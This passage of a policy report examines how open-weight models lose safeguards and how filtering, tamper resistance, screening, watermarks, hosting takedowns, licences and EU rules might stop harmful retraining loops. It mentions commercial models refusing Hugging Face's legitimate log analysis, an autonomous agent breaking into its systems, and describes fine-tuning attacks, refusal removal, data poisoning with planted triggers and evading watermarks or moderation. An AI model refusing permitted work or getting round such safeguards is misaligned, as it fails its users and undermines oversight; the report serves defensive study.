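A new crawl could pick up generated images, though probably very few. If it contained as many known abuse links as LAION-5B, and 1% of them led to generated images, as in the foundation's count for 2025, that would be about 22 links among billions. The true number could be several times higher, especially now that the foundation is finding more generated images, but photographs would still be the larger problem.

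### What carries over to text models

A rise in harm is not enough to establish a feedback loop in which models learn from each other's harmful outputs. Generated abuse videos surged in the same year that several new open video models came out, and those new models are a simpler explanation than a loop. Harmful output from text models could likewise grow each year because developers keep releasing more capable models.

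Text datasets can also be contaminated by accident, since web crawls gather toxic text as well as illegal images. Hash lists, the remedy for images, work less well for text. They work for abuse images because the same files circulate repeatedly, the files are illegal in themselves, and specialist organisations catalogue them. Most toxic text is legal, its meaning depends on context, and changing a word defeats an exact match without making an insult less hurtful. Developers who screen text therefore depend mainly on classifiers, which LAION found inadequate on their own for images. Hash lists have a similar weakness with generated images, because a new image won't match any list until someone has found and catalogued it.

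There is less reason to expect an equivalent of text models' broad misalignment in image generators. The counts of imitation models don't measure whether learning one person's likeness changes how a model depicts other people.

The biggest difference from text models is that amplification matters less. A first-generation model that imitates a real person can be used to humiliate that person indefinitely, and every copy lets someone else do the same. Later generations could prolong the harm without becoming more extreme. Whether the average output is getting worse matters more for abusive text aimed at nobody in particular, but a text model used to harass someone by name could also do lasting damage without any amplification.

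## Which technical measures could stop the loop?

Blocking any one of the loop's four steps would stop harm from compounding, though a single altered model could still do a lot of damage. The table sorts the main technical measures by the step they affect.

| Measure | Step affected | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the original training data | Production and training | Original developer |
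| Training the model to resist tampering | Training | Original developer |
| Worst-case testing | Release of the original model, before the loop starts | Original developer |
| Protection during fine-tuning | Training | Whoever runs the fine-tuning |
| Screening synthetic text | Selection | Whoever assembles the dataset |
| Dataset records and watermarks | Selection | Whoever produces the text and whoever collects it |

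The original developer acts before release, so its measures reach everyone who downloads the model, including people who want an abusive one. The other measures depend on people later in the loop cooperating. Anyone trying to build an abusive model won't cooperate, so those later measures are mostly useful against an accidental loop.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model pretrained on almost no text about a dangerous subject is hard to teach that subject later. They chose biology related to weapons and measured the models' knowledge of it with harmless stand-in questions. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text,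 one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data.

The filter had two stages. A simple program first checked each pretraining document for technical terms on a blocklist and approved those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small classifier then judged the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the total, which must have included many harmless biology documents.

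The filtered models performed much worse than the unfiltered one on the dangerous subject and about as well on tests of general knowledge and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the missing material, and the models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid an alternative method called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects.

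Filtering has limits even for biology. A filtered model could still answer a question if the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried. They also mixed deliberately false biology documents into the training data, hoping to make the real facts harder to relearn. This had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject.

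Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning are also cheap. The attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the cost at about $200. Getting suitable text is a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research datasets and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. It isn't known whether larger models would be easier or harder to retrain, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of the question.

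Partial filtering may achieve very little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two performed about equally well on biology, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

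### Why filtering is weaker against toxicity

Filtering biology out of training data works partly because the missing material is specialised and hard to replace. Abusive text requires no specialist knowledge and is easy to replace. The feedback loop also produces more of it, since an altered model can write as much abuse as anyone wants to train on.

A filter would also have to catch nearly all the abusive text. If abuse made up 0.1% of a 550-billion-token collection, a filter that caught 95% of it would still leave about 27.5 million tokens. That is much less than the biology text used in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, but a model needs much less training to learn insults than to learn virology. GPT-2 Small learned to write toxic stories by default from 130,000 documents, and ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of a chatbot's refusals.

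The experimental evidence also suggests that filtering is a poor defence against toxicity. Maini et al. and Li et al. filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data. O'Brien et al. report that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien et al. also ran further tests on Maini et al.'s models and found that those trained on filtered data weren't consistently better at resisting harmful fine-tuning.

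Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies that don't depend on precise knowledge, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests. By contrast, facts about virology come from a small subset of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily work them out. They present this as speculation, but it fits the results so far. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) similarly judged, in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, that filtering may work better against complex harms such as help with weapons than against offensive text.

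Filtering might still make a model less abusive by default, as further training on non-toxic web pages did for GPT-2. That would help ordinary users and slightly reduce the toxic text that reaches the web by accident, but it wouldn't stop anyone from retraining the model. A filter with the same faults as Perspective would also remove harmless text by and about people who are often targets of abuse.

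### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a finished model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a well-known method called TAR. It starts by scrambling the model's internal representation of dangerous material. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks achieve less. In outline, training looks for the weights that minimise

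average harm after a simulated attack + λ × loss of ordinary ability

where λ sets how much ordinary ability matters. One version of the paper reports that TAR resisted attacks of hundreds of steps in tests against 26 simulated attackers.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, after its developers had claimed it could resist attacks for up to 5,000 steps. Results for the same attack varied widely between runs. The published figures fell within the range, but in some runs the model's accuracy on the restricted biology questions rose from about 25%, the level of random guessing, to over 60%. That was close to the original model's accuracy, so the safeguard had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The researchers found similar problems with a second method, RepNoise, which in some runs left the model almost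 as harmful as an unprotected one.

TAR also seriously damaged the model before anyone attacked it. The table compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the second TAR version that Qi and colleagues tested.

| Test | Original model | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
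| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model protected with TAR often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects, possibly because the extra training had weakened its original refusals. A developer who used TAR to block access to biological knowledge could therefore make the model more willing to write abuse.

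Newer defences have not done much better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, five of which had extra protection, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they searched for the settings that did the most harm without lowering the model's score on a general-ability test by more than a tenth. Every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12 compared with an unprotected Llama, but accuracy on the ability test fell from about 45% to 18%. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggested that larger ones are just as vulnerable.

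The defences worked better against much weaker attacks, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. A carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, though only from 0.56 to 0.41 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. These weaker attacks are closer to an accidental loop, in which a little harmful text gets into an otherwise ordinary dataset, so tamper resistance could be worth having even if it fails against a determined attacker. But Hossain and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, so the benefit may not extend to toxic language.

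### Protection while someone else fine-tunes

Some defences work during fine-tuning itself. A recent example comes from Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a paper on models that write code. Their method, SafeHold, is for companies that fine-tune models on data that customers upload. The company adds two goals to the customer's training:

total loss = loss on the customer's data + penalty for changing how answers begin + loss on complete refusals

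The penalty compares the model's first-word probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original. The last term trains the model to write whole refusals to eight harmful requests that the company chooses in advance.

SafeHold lowered the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 72 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data. Models fine-tuned with it refused only 2.7% of harmless requests and solved more programming problems than models fine-tuned without it.

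Tian and colleagues included the last term because a refusal at the start of an answer doesn't guarantee a refusal overall. They looked at 32 requests for which one fine-tuned model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal. For 22 of them, the model began to refuse and then gave harmful content anyway.

SafeHold can't protect a downloadable model, because anyone who downloads it controls the training and can leave out the extra terms. It might still help people who fine-tune open models for harmless purposes and want to keep the refusals. If many of them adopted it, fewer models would lose their safeguards by accident.

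### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't stop people from retraining its model can still test how harmful a retrained version might be. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained a near-final version of the larger model to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with considerable expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

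OpenAI assessed how dangerous the retrained model was in absolute terms and how much the release would add to what people could already download. The retrained model generally did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and this contributed to its decision to publish.

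Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival models the same harmful training, so they probably overestimated how far gpt-oss was ahead. This makes their conclusion about the added risk more cautious than it looks. But comparing each release only with models that are already public can hide a large total increase in capability. If five developers in turn each released a model 4 points more capable than the last, each increase would look small, but together they would add 20 points. The absolute threshold matters because it doesn't move when another developer releases a stronger model.

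Worst-case testing is still uncommon. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open models rigorously test what their models can do after their safeguards are removed.

Wallace and colleagues didn't test for toxic language or repeated retraining. One round is probably enough to find the worst case for refusals. To learn whether toxicity compounds, a developer would have to run several generations, keeping the most abusive outputs each time and continuing from the latest model. Roe and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would be affordable with small models.

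### Screening synthetic text

Whoever assembles a dataset can run a classifier over it and discard the toxic examples. The theory of selection gives a rough idea of how good the classifier must be. In the worked example with large K, curators' preferences multiplied the odds of a toxic output by 2.72 in every round. If a screen removes a fraction c of the toxic examples and none of the harmless ones, it multiplies those odds by 1 − c. The combined factor is

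2.72 × (1 − c)

This is below 1 when c exceeds about 63%, so even a mediocre screen would make toxicity decline. A screen that caught 90% would cut the odds by almost three-quarters each round.

This calculation assumes that the screen's mistakes are random, but real classifiers consistently miss certain kinds of output. If the screen catches 90% of the original model's toxic outputs but always misses the other 10%, perhaps because they use coded language, the missed kind starts at only 0.1% of all outputs. The screen never removes these outputs, so their share grows to 13% after five rounds and 96% after ten. Without any screen, toxicity would reach 60% after five rounds, so the screen delays the growth by only about 2.3 rounds.

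Adding a second classifier that misses different kinds of abuse should therefore help more than making the first one stricter. Regular human checks would also help, since people could notice a new kind of abuse as it became common. In an accidental loop, the pressure towards toxicity should be weaker than in this example, so screening has a better chance of keeping up.

Removing nearly all the harmful documents from the training data isn't always enough to protect a model. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which just 250 malicious documents made a model produce unwanted output in response to particular prompts, though planting a hidden response like this is different from giving a model an abusive style.

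### Would screening catch traits in harmless-looking data?

A toxicity classifier scores only the visible text, so it would miss most traits hidden in data such as the number sequences. Hossain and colleagues also note that people can design harmful training data to get past moderation on commercial fine-tuning services.

A dataset's subject is also a poor predictor of its effects. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on three harmful datasets, two about code and one about general topics. The general one weakened the model's refusals of malicious coding requests the most, and 98% of the attacks in one set of these requests succeeded. A good screen should flag all three datasets because they were openly harmful, but someone who checked only the code-related examples in a mixed collection would miss the most damaging ones.

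Screening training data by which model wrote it may be more effective than screening by content. Subliminal learning is usually strongest when the model that wrote the data and the model that learns from it share a base. A developer could therefore reject text from modified models that share its own model's base, even if the text looks harmless, though this would require a reliable record of each text's source. It could also train a small copy of its model on the dataset and compare it with a control, which would catch some effects that aren't visible in the text.

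### Dataset records

Recording which model wrote each dataset could help prevent a loop as well as reveal one. Publishers can attach this information as metadata and add a digital signature, which shows whether anyone has changed the record since. The signature can't show that the record was true when the publisher signed it, so someone who trains on an uncensored model's output can still sign a false record.

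Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry without the publisher's help. Bengio and colleagues describe methods for inferring whether one model was fine-tuned from another. These methods could fill gaps in the family trees on Hugging Face, but comparing weights doesn't show which model generated the training text.

Records of where datasets came from would probably be most useful to people who want to avoid a loop. A careful developer could exclude datasets without a known author, though this would also exclude a lot of good data. Most of the toxic datasets that Lin and colleagues found had no stated origin, so this rule would have excluded them even if no classifier had flagged them.

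### Watermarking generated text

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-made. In a typical design, the program that runs the model uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each word, then makes the words in one half, called the green words, slightly more likely. The split changes from word to word, so readers shouldn't notice anything unusual.

A detector with the key counts the green words. In ordinary text of T words, about half should be green, with a standard deviation of √T/2. The detector calculates

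z = (number of green words − T/2) / (√T/2)

A 400-word text would contain about 200 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. If the detector counts 240, the z-score is 4, which would happen by chance in only about one text in 30,000. Short posts are much harder to identify. With 25 words, 15 green ones give a z-score of only 1.

If most generated text carried a watermark, developers could filter that text out of web crawls or limit its share of the training data. This would increase the share of human text, which limits how far harm can grow. But a watermark doesn't indicate whether a text is harmful, so removing all watermarked text could also discard a lot of useful synthetic data.

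Watermarking is weak for open models mainly because the program that generates the text usually adds the watermark, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can use a program that doesn't. Developers can instead put an identifying pattern in the weights, but fine-tuning changes the weights, and researchers are still studying how well the pattern survives. Bengio and colleagues say that people can remove, forge or degrade these signals with fairly simple methods.

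Watermarks are least likely to appear on the text that matters most here, the output of deliberately altered models. A missing watermark is not evidence that a person wrote the text. Watermarking could still keep some commercial chatbots' output out of training data, but that output is less likely to be abusive.

### Fewer layers of defence

Since every safeguard has weaknesses, Bengio and colleagues recommend using several in layers, so that one may catch what another misses. They describe four layers: safer training, filters around the deployed model, monitoring after release, and preparing society to cope with the harm that remains. Someone who runs an open model at home can switch off the filters and avoid much of the monitoring, so prevention depends mostly on the original training. The update describes technical safeguards for open models as immature, and notes that fewer than 100 fine-tuning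 examples can reverse some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff reached similar conclusions in a statement of research priorities that followed a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. They judged that careful selection of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, but said researchers don't yet understand which abilities it works for. They called for more worst-case testing and better ways to trace harmful models. They also gave more weight than in 2025 to preparing society for misuse, because prevention alone isn't reliable once a model's weights are public.

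Stephen Casper, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, helped to write both assessments, so they are not independent of each other or of the research they assess. Their shared confidence in filtering rests heavily on those experiments, which tested one field of biology in fairly small models.

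## What can hosting platforms and licences do?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, most technical safeguards depend on other people's cooperation. Hosting platforms have more influence, because altered models reach the public largely through a few websites. A host can interrupt publication, the last step of the loop, by refusing a model.

Hosts can often interrupt the selection of training data too, since they also store datasets. Lin and colleagues found that publishers of uncensored models named 719 training datasets, 98% of them on Hugging Face. Each dataset was used to train about five uncensored models on average, so removing a toxic dataset might help more than removing one model trained on it. But anyone with an altered model can use it to generate a replacement dataset, and people who edit weights directly don't need harmful answers to train on.

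### A host's powers

A host can delete a model or dataset, suspend the uploader, attach a warning label, hide the item from search results or require people to request access. Labels and search limits mainly protect people who might find the item by accident, since anyone with the link can still download it.

Gating requires users to request access to a model before they can download it. On Hugging Face, the uploader decides whether to check each request or approve them all automatically, so someone who wants an altered model to spread can give access to everyone who requests it. Gating an original model also doesn't stop someone who has access from publishing an ungated derivative. Longpre and colleagues found that gated models, including Meta's Llama series, made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025.

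Hosts have more control over applications that run on their own computers, because they can filter requests and answers, just as the developer of a private model can.

### Hugging Face's rules and what it removes

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy with commentary, shows that the rules in force in October 2026 dated from April 2025. Hugging Face bans all sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. Uploaders must also reduce the risk that people will use their models to make child abuse material or "pro-terror material", although ConductAtlas lists this as a duty for Australian users. ConductAtlas notes that the company can also restrict content outside the listed categories case by case. The policy therefore gives Hugging Face enough authority to remove an abusive model.

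Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). An uncensored model, which has merely stopped refusing requests, isn't obviously designed for any of these purposes. In July 2026, the site held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

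In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Another altered GLM-5.3 by the same person stayed up, as did other people's models marketed for attacks. The makers of one of those models claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one model. If it removed that model because of its name, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing names that don't mention attacks.

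Lin and colleagues found that 1,916 of their uncensored models (16.5%) carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences", and they treat these as models that Hugging Face had flagged for violating its policy. This probably overstates how much the company's moderators did, because uploaders can add the label themselves and a labelled model can remain available. Moderators did not necessarily miss the other 83.5%, since the census included ordinary releases such as Mistral-7B. A better comparison is with the 3,446 models advertised for adult role-play. Even if every label belonged to one of those, only about 56% of them would have had a warning.

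Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (September 2026) announced that Nvidia, the chipmaker he runs, had agreed to buy the site for $12.93 billion and would keep it open to models from every developer. It isn't clear whether the deal has closed. Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026) reports that Huang expects Nvidia's engineering to help with safety and model evaluation, among other things. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to Hugging Face's content policy by October 21.

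### Could a host check every model?

Lin and colleagues describe Hugging Face's moderation as dependent on user reports and recommend that the platform look for uncensored models itself. The platform already does something similar for malware. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a partner company scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading.

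Such scans can cover the whole site. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes an outside researcher's check of all 3.27 million public models in November 2026. The check found five files with hidden malware, including two advertised as uncensored models. But inspecting files can't reveal harmful answers, which show up only when somebody runs the model.

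Running every model would be slow, since Lin and colleagues estimate that just installing one takes at least 10 minutes. At that rate, installing every model on the site would take about 62 years on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand. It would be much faster to start with a program like theirs, which checks descriptions and family links, and then run only the models it flags.

The program shouldn't make the final decision. In tests with equal numbers of censored and uncensored models, it wrongly flagged a little over 1% of the censored ones. Suppose 12,000 of 3 million models are uncensored and the error rates stay the same. The program would find nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 34,000 others, so almost three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Installing all 46,000 flagged models for testing would take one machine less than a year. The error rate on the whole site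 could be quite different, since most models there have nothing to do with safeguards.

A host could also start by reviewing the most popular models. About 920 models in Lin and colleagues' census had more than 10,000 downloads each, few enough for people to check.

### Do takedowns work?

Deleting an altered model often achieves little, because other accounts have already repackaged it. The repackagers are a better target. According to 10a Labs, 22 producers made 31% of the original uncensored models. Removing those originals would delete about 1,080 models, or 9% of the uncensored models it counted, while removing the copies published by three repackagers would delete about 4,200, or more than a third.

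Hugging Face would need to remove individual models rather than just close the three accounts. One of the accounts held more than 26,000 models, of which at most 6% were uncensored.

Another of the three has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies. This happened after 10a Labs had collected its data, and 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account. The removal would be a good test of whether takedowns work, but nobody seems to have measured its effect. 10a Labs states that the copies persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many it found. Researchers could use its list of the 936 models to search for equivalent versions on other accounts and sites, then compare those versions' downloads with those of similar models that stayed up.

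Other people could probably replace the missing copies fairly easily. Compression is largely automated, and Lin and colleagues note that Hugging Face offers a service for it. The largest repackager works partly from public requests, so its users could ask someone else. Three accounts may dominate because they are convenient rather than because few people can do the work. Acting against them would reach further than acting against producers, but Hugging Face might have to do so repeatedly and also restrict its own compression service.

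How quickly a platform removes a model also matters. The uncensored models that Lin and colleagues traced to five other hosts had come directly from Hugging Face, according to the descriptions there. Removing a model before it spreads could prevent such copies, but removing it later would leave them in place. Even malware can remain available elsewhere, as Faisal reports that one of the five malicious models was still on another site after Hugging Face had disabled it.

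Cooperation between hosts would help. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to all six platforms. Two promised improvements, including the one hosting the most copies from Hugging Face.

Late takedowns may still help stop harm from compounding. Most surviving copies are compressed, which makes them easy to chat with but less convenient to train further. Someone who can't find an uncompressed version of the latest derivative may go back to the developer's official release. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, restarting from the original model removed almost all of the growth that preference training had caused. Nobody has tested whether takedowns lead people to restart from the original model.

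### Models of real people and the role of payment companies

The largest known removal involved image models. In May 2025, the site where Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 "Celebrity" models announced a ban on models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from card payment processors. A site that depends on paying customers can't easily ignore these processors, which can act without waiting for a court or a new law.

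The site gave uploaders short notice before it removed the models. Its users had already begun to organise an archive, and they copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues counted at the end of 2024. The ban therefore probably made these models harder to find, although the 15% excludes private copies and copies on other sites, and people may have saved the most popular models first. A ban without notice would have given users less time to make copies.

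Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes Hugging Face's response that July. A spokeswoman said its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any models that did. She didn't answer when asked whether the company was looking for them itself.

A year later, Hugging Face still hosted similar tools. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) covers a European watchdog's study, which found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group than those nine.

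Payment companies would have less influence over Hugging Face if Nvidia owned it, since Nvidia could pay for the servers without income from card payments. Payment companies are also poor substitutes for regulators, because they have no particular expertise in AI and a person whose lawful model is removed because of their pressure may have nowhere to appeal.

### What removals could cost

Some people have good reasons to use models that refuse less. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face needed one in July, after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. The company tried to use leading commercial models to help analyse its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. This is a strong argument for keeping capable open models available to defenders, but a weaker one for hosting uncensored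 derivatives, because the article describes GLM-5.2 only as an open-weight model, not as one with its safeguards removed.

Researchers who work on toxicity also need toxic material. Xu and colleagues trained an abusive GPT-2 to make another model less abusive, and people who build hate-speech classifiers need examples of hate speech. A ban on all such models and datasets would obstruct this work. Gating would suit these researchers better, provided that someone other than the uploader checked who was requesting access.

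Stokel-Walker's interviewees disagreed about where to draw the line. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thought offering the resulting models to everyone was different. The developer of one program for removing refusals said it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make direct editing possible, felt torn.

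Woodward's argument seems stronger where people would need skill or money to make the model themselves. It has become weaker for models with their refusals removed, because the program from late 2025 lets people with little expertise remove them. It still applies to a model that someone has trained over several generations to be more abusive, since a person who can't download it would have to repeat the work.

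### Licences that restrict harmful use

A developer can also attach conditions to the weights. Traditional open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, let people use a model for any purpose. Acceptable-use licences forbid certain uses, usually including harassment and illegal activity. The best-known examples are Meta's Llama licences and the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family that includes the licence for the original Stable Diffusion.

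For a feedback loop, the most important clauses are those about training another model on the first one's output.

| Licence | Limits on harmful use | Training other models on its output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Yes | Forbidden for other large language models, except Llama 2 and its derivatives |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Yes | Allowed, but the name of a published model must begin with "Llama" |
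| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion, 2022) | Yes, and derivatives must keep them | Allowed, but a model trained this way to perform similarly counts as a derivative |
| Apache 2.0 | No | Allowed |

The OpenRAIL-M licence comes closest to covering retraining on harmful outputs, because its restrictions can pass to a new model through generated data as well as through copied weights. But a language model trained on a few thousand abusive posts might not "perform similarly" to the model that generated them, in which case the restrictions might not apply. Someone who finds the posts online may also never have agreed to the licence. The Llama 3.1 naming rule would make some chains of retrained models easier to trace if people followed it.

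Usually only the licensor, such as Meta, can enforce a licence. It can end the user's permission, sue, or ask a host to remove the model. Someone harassed with the model's output generally can't enforce the licence, because they aren't a party to it. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices for intellectual property, but an uploader can contest one, and the claimant then has 14 US business days to take legal action. A copyright claim may also fail, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

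No developer is known to have sued over harmful use of an open-weight model. Meta sent takedown notices in March 2023, after the weights of its first Llama model leaked, but it was objecting to unauthorised copying.

Since Llama 3.2, Meta's acceptable-use policy has forbidden people to intentionally remove safety measures. Meta would have many models to act against if it enforced this rule. By 10a Labs' figures, roughly 30% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face are based on Llama, though many of these are built on versions released before the rule.

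People also ignore licence conditions that are much easier to check, such as bans on commercial use. Lin and colleagues identified 98 uncensored open models behind 52 web applications. Of those models, 25 had licences that ruled out commercial use, and 25 of the applications were breaking such terms. Rules against harassment are harder to police, because the harmful use may happen on someone's own computer.

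Many of the relevant models carry no such rules. The model that wrote the collection of racist text derives from Mistral-7B, which has an Apache licence, as do most of Alibaba's recent Qwen models. Longpre and colleagues found that models with acceptable-use licences fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. These figures don't support their statement that licences with use conditions are increasing. Models with no documented licence made up another 31.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 17.3% in 2022 and earlier, so many users would have had trouble finding out what the developer allowed.

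## What have governments required or proposed for open weights?

Laws can bind people who ignore a platform's rules or a developer's licence. Most of the measures below apply to releasing very large models or to making illegal images, and none prohibits training one model on toxic text generated by another.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Step of the loop it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
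| EU rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Original developers, and modifiers above a computing threshold | Release of the original model, before the loop starts |
| EU ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Applies since December 2, 2026 | Suppliers and users | Production and publication, for images, video and audio |
| UK offence on tools for making child abuse images | Enacted in 2026 | Makers, owners and suppliers | Training and publication, for images |
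| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Original developers | Release of the largest models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Original developers | Release of the largest models |
| US testing before release | Voluntary, with open models reportedly exempt | Nobody | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody, though companies have made commitments | Possibly release of the original model |
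| US procurement bans on Chinese models | Partial | Public-sector users | None |

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the developer that first puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those duties and, though not binding, are the basis for its enforcement. They normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

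Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, because releasing weights reveals little about the training data.

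To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, require no payment, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The licence may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, and the developer may verify users before they download the model. A licence that restricts use above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do, doesn't qualify.

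The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission gives an approximation for large language models that use all their parameters for every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters would pass the limit after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, even if the weights are public.

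These duties could indirectly affect repeated retraining on harmful outputs if they led developers to test how a model might behave after people modify it. The guidelines seem to support such testing because light fine-tuning is easy to foresee, and one reason they give for making heavy modifiers responsible is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee such large changes. But the EU's code of practice for these models concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a developer could follow it closely without testing for abusive language.

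### Why fine-tuning falls far below the threshold

In the Commission's view, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

In full fine-tuning, the factor 6 × parameters appears on both sides and cancels, so the modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

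In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would have a threshold of 12 trillion tokens. The table compares that threshold with runs like those in the experiments on single rounds of training and on filtered models. The first three rows assume 300 tokens per example and 500 per document.

| Fine-tuning run | Tokens processed | How many times larger the threshold is |
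|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, five passes | 15,000 | 800 million |
| 15,000 harmless Dolly examples, one pass | 4.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 130,000 toxic documents, three passes | 195 million | 62,000 |
| Retraining a filtered model on dangerous biology | 300 million | 40,000 |

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. For the example model, the lower threshold corresponds to about 3.3 trillion tokens, which is still 11,000 times the largest run in the table.

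The guidelines don't explain how to count a chain of modifications by different people. Even if the Commission added them all together, reaching the threshold would take 40,000 rounds as large as the biology run.

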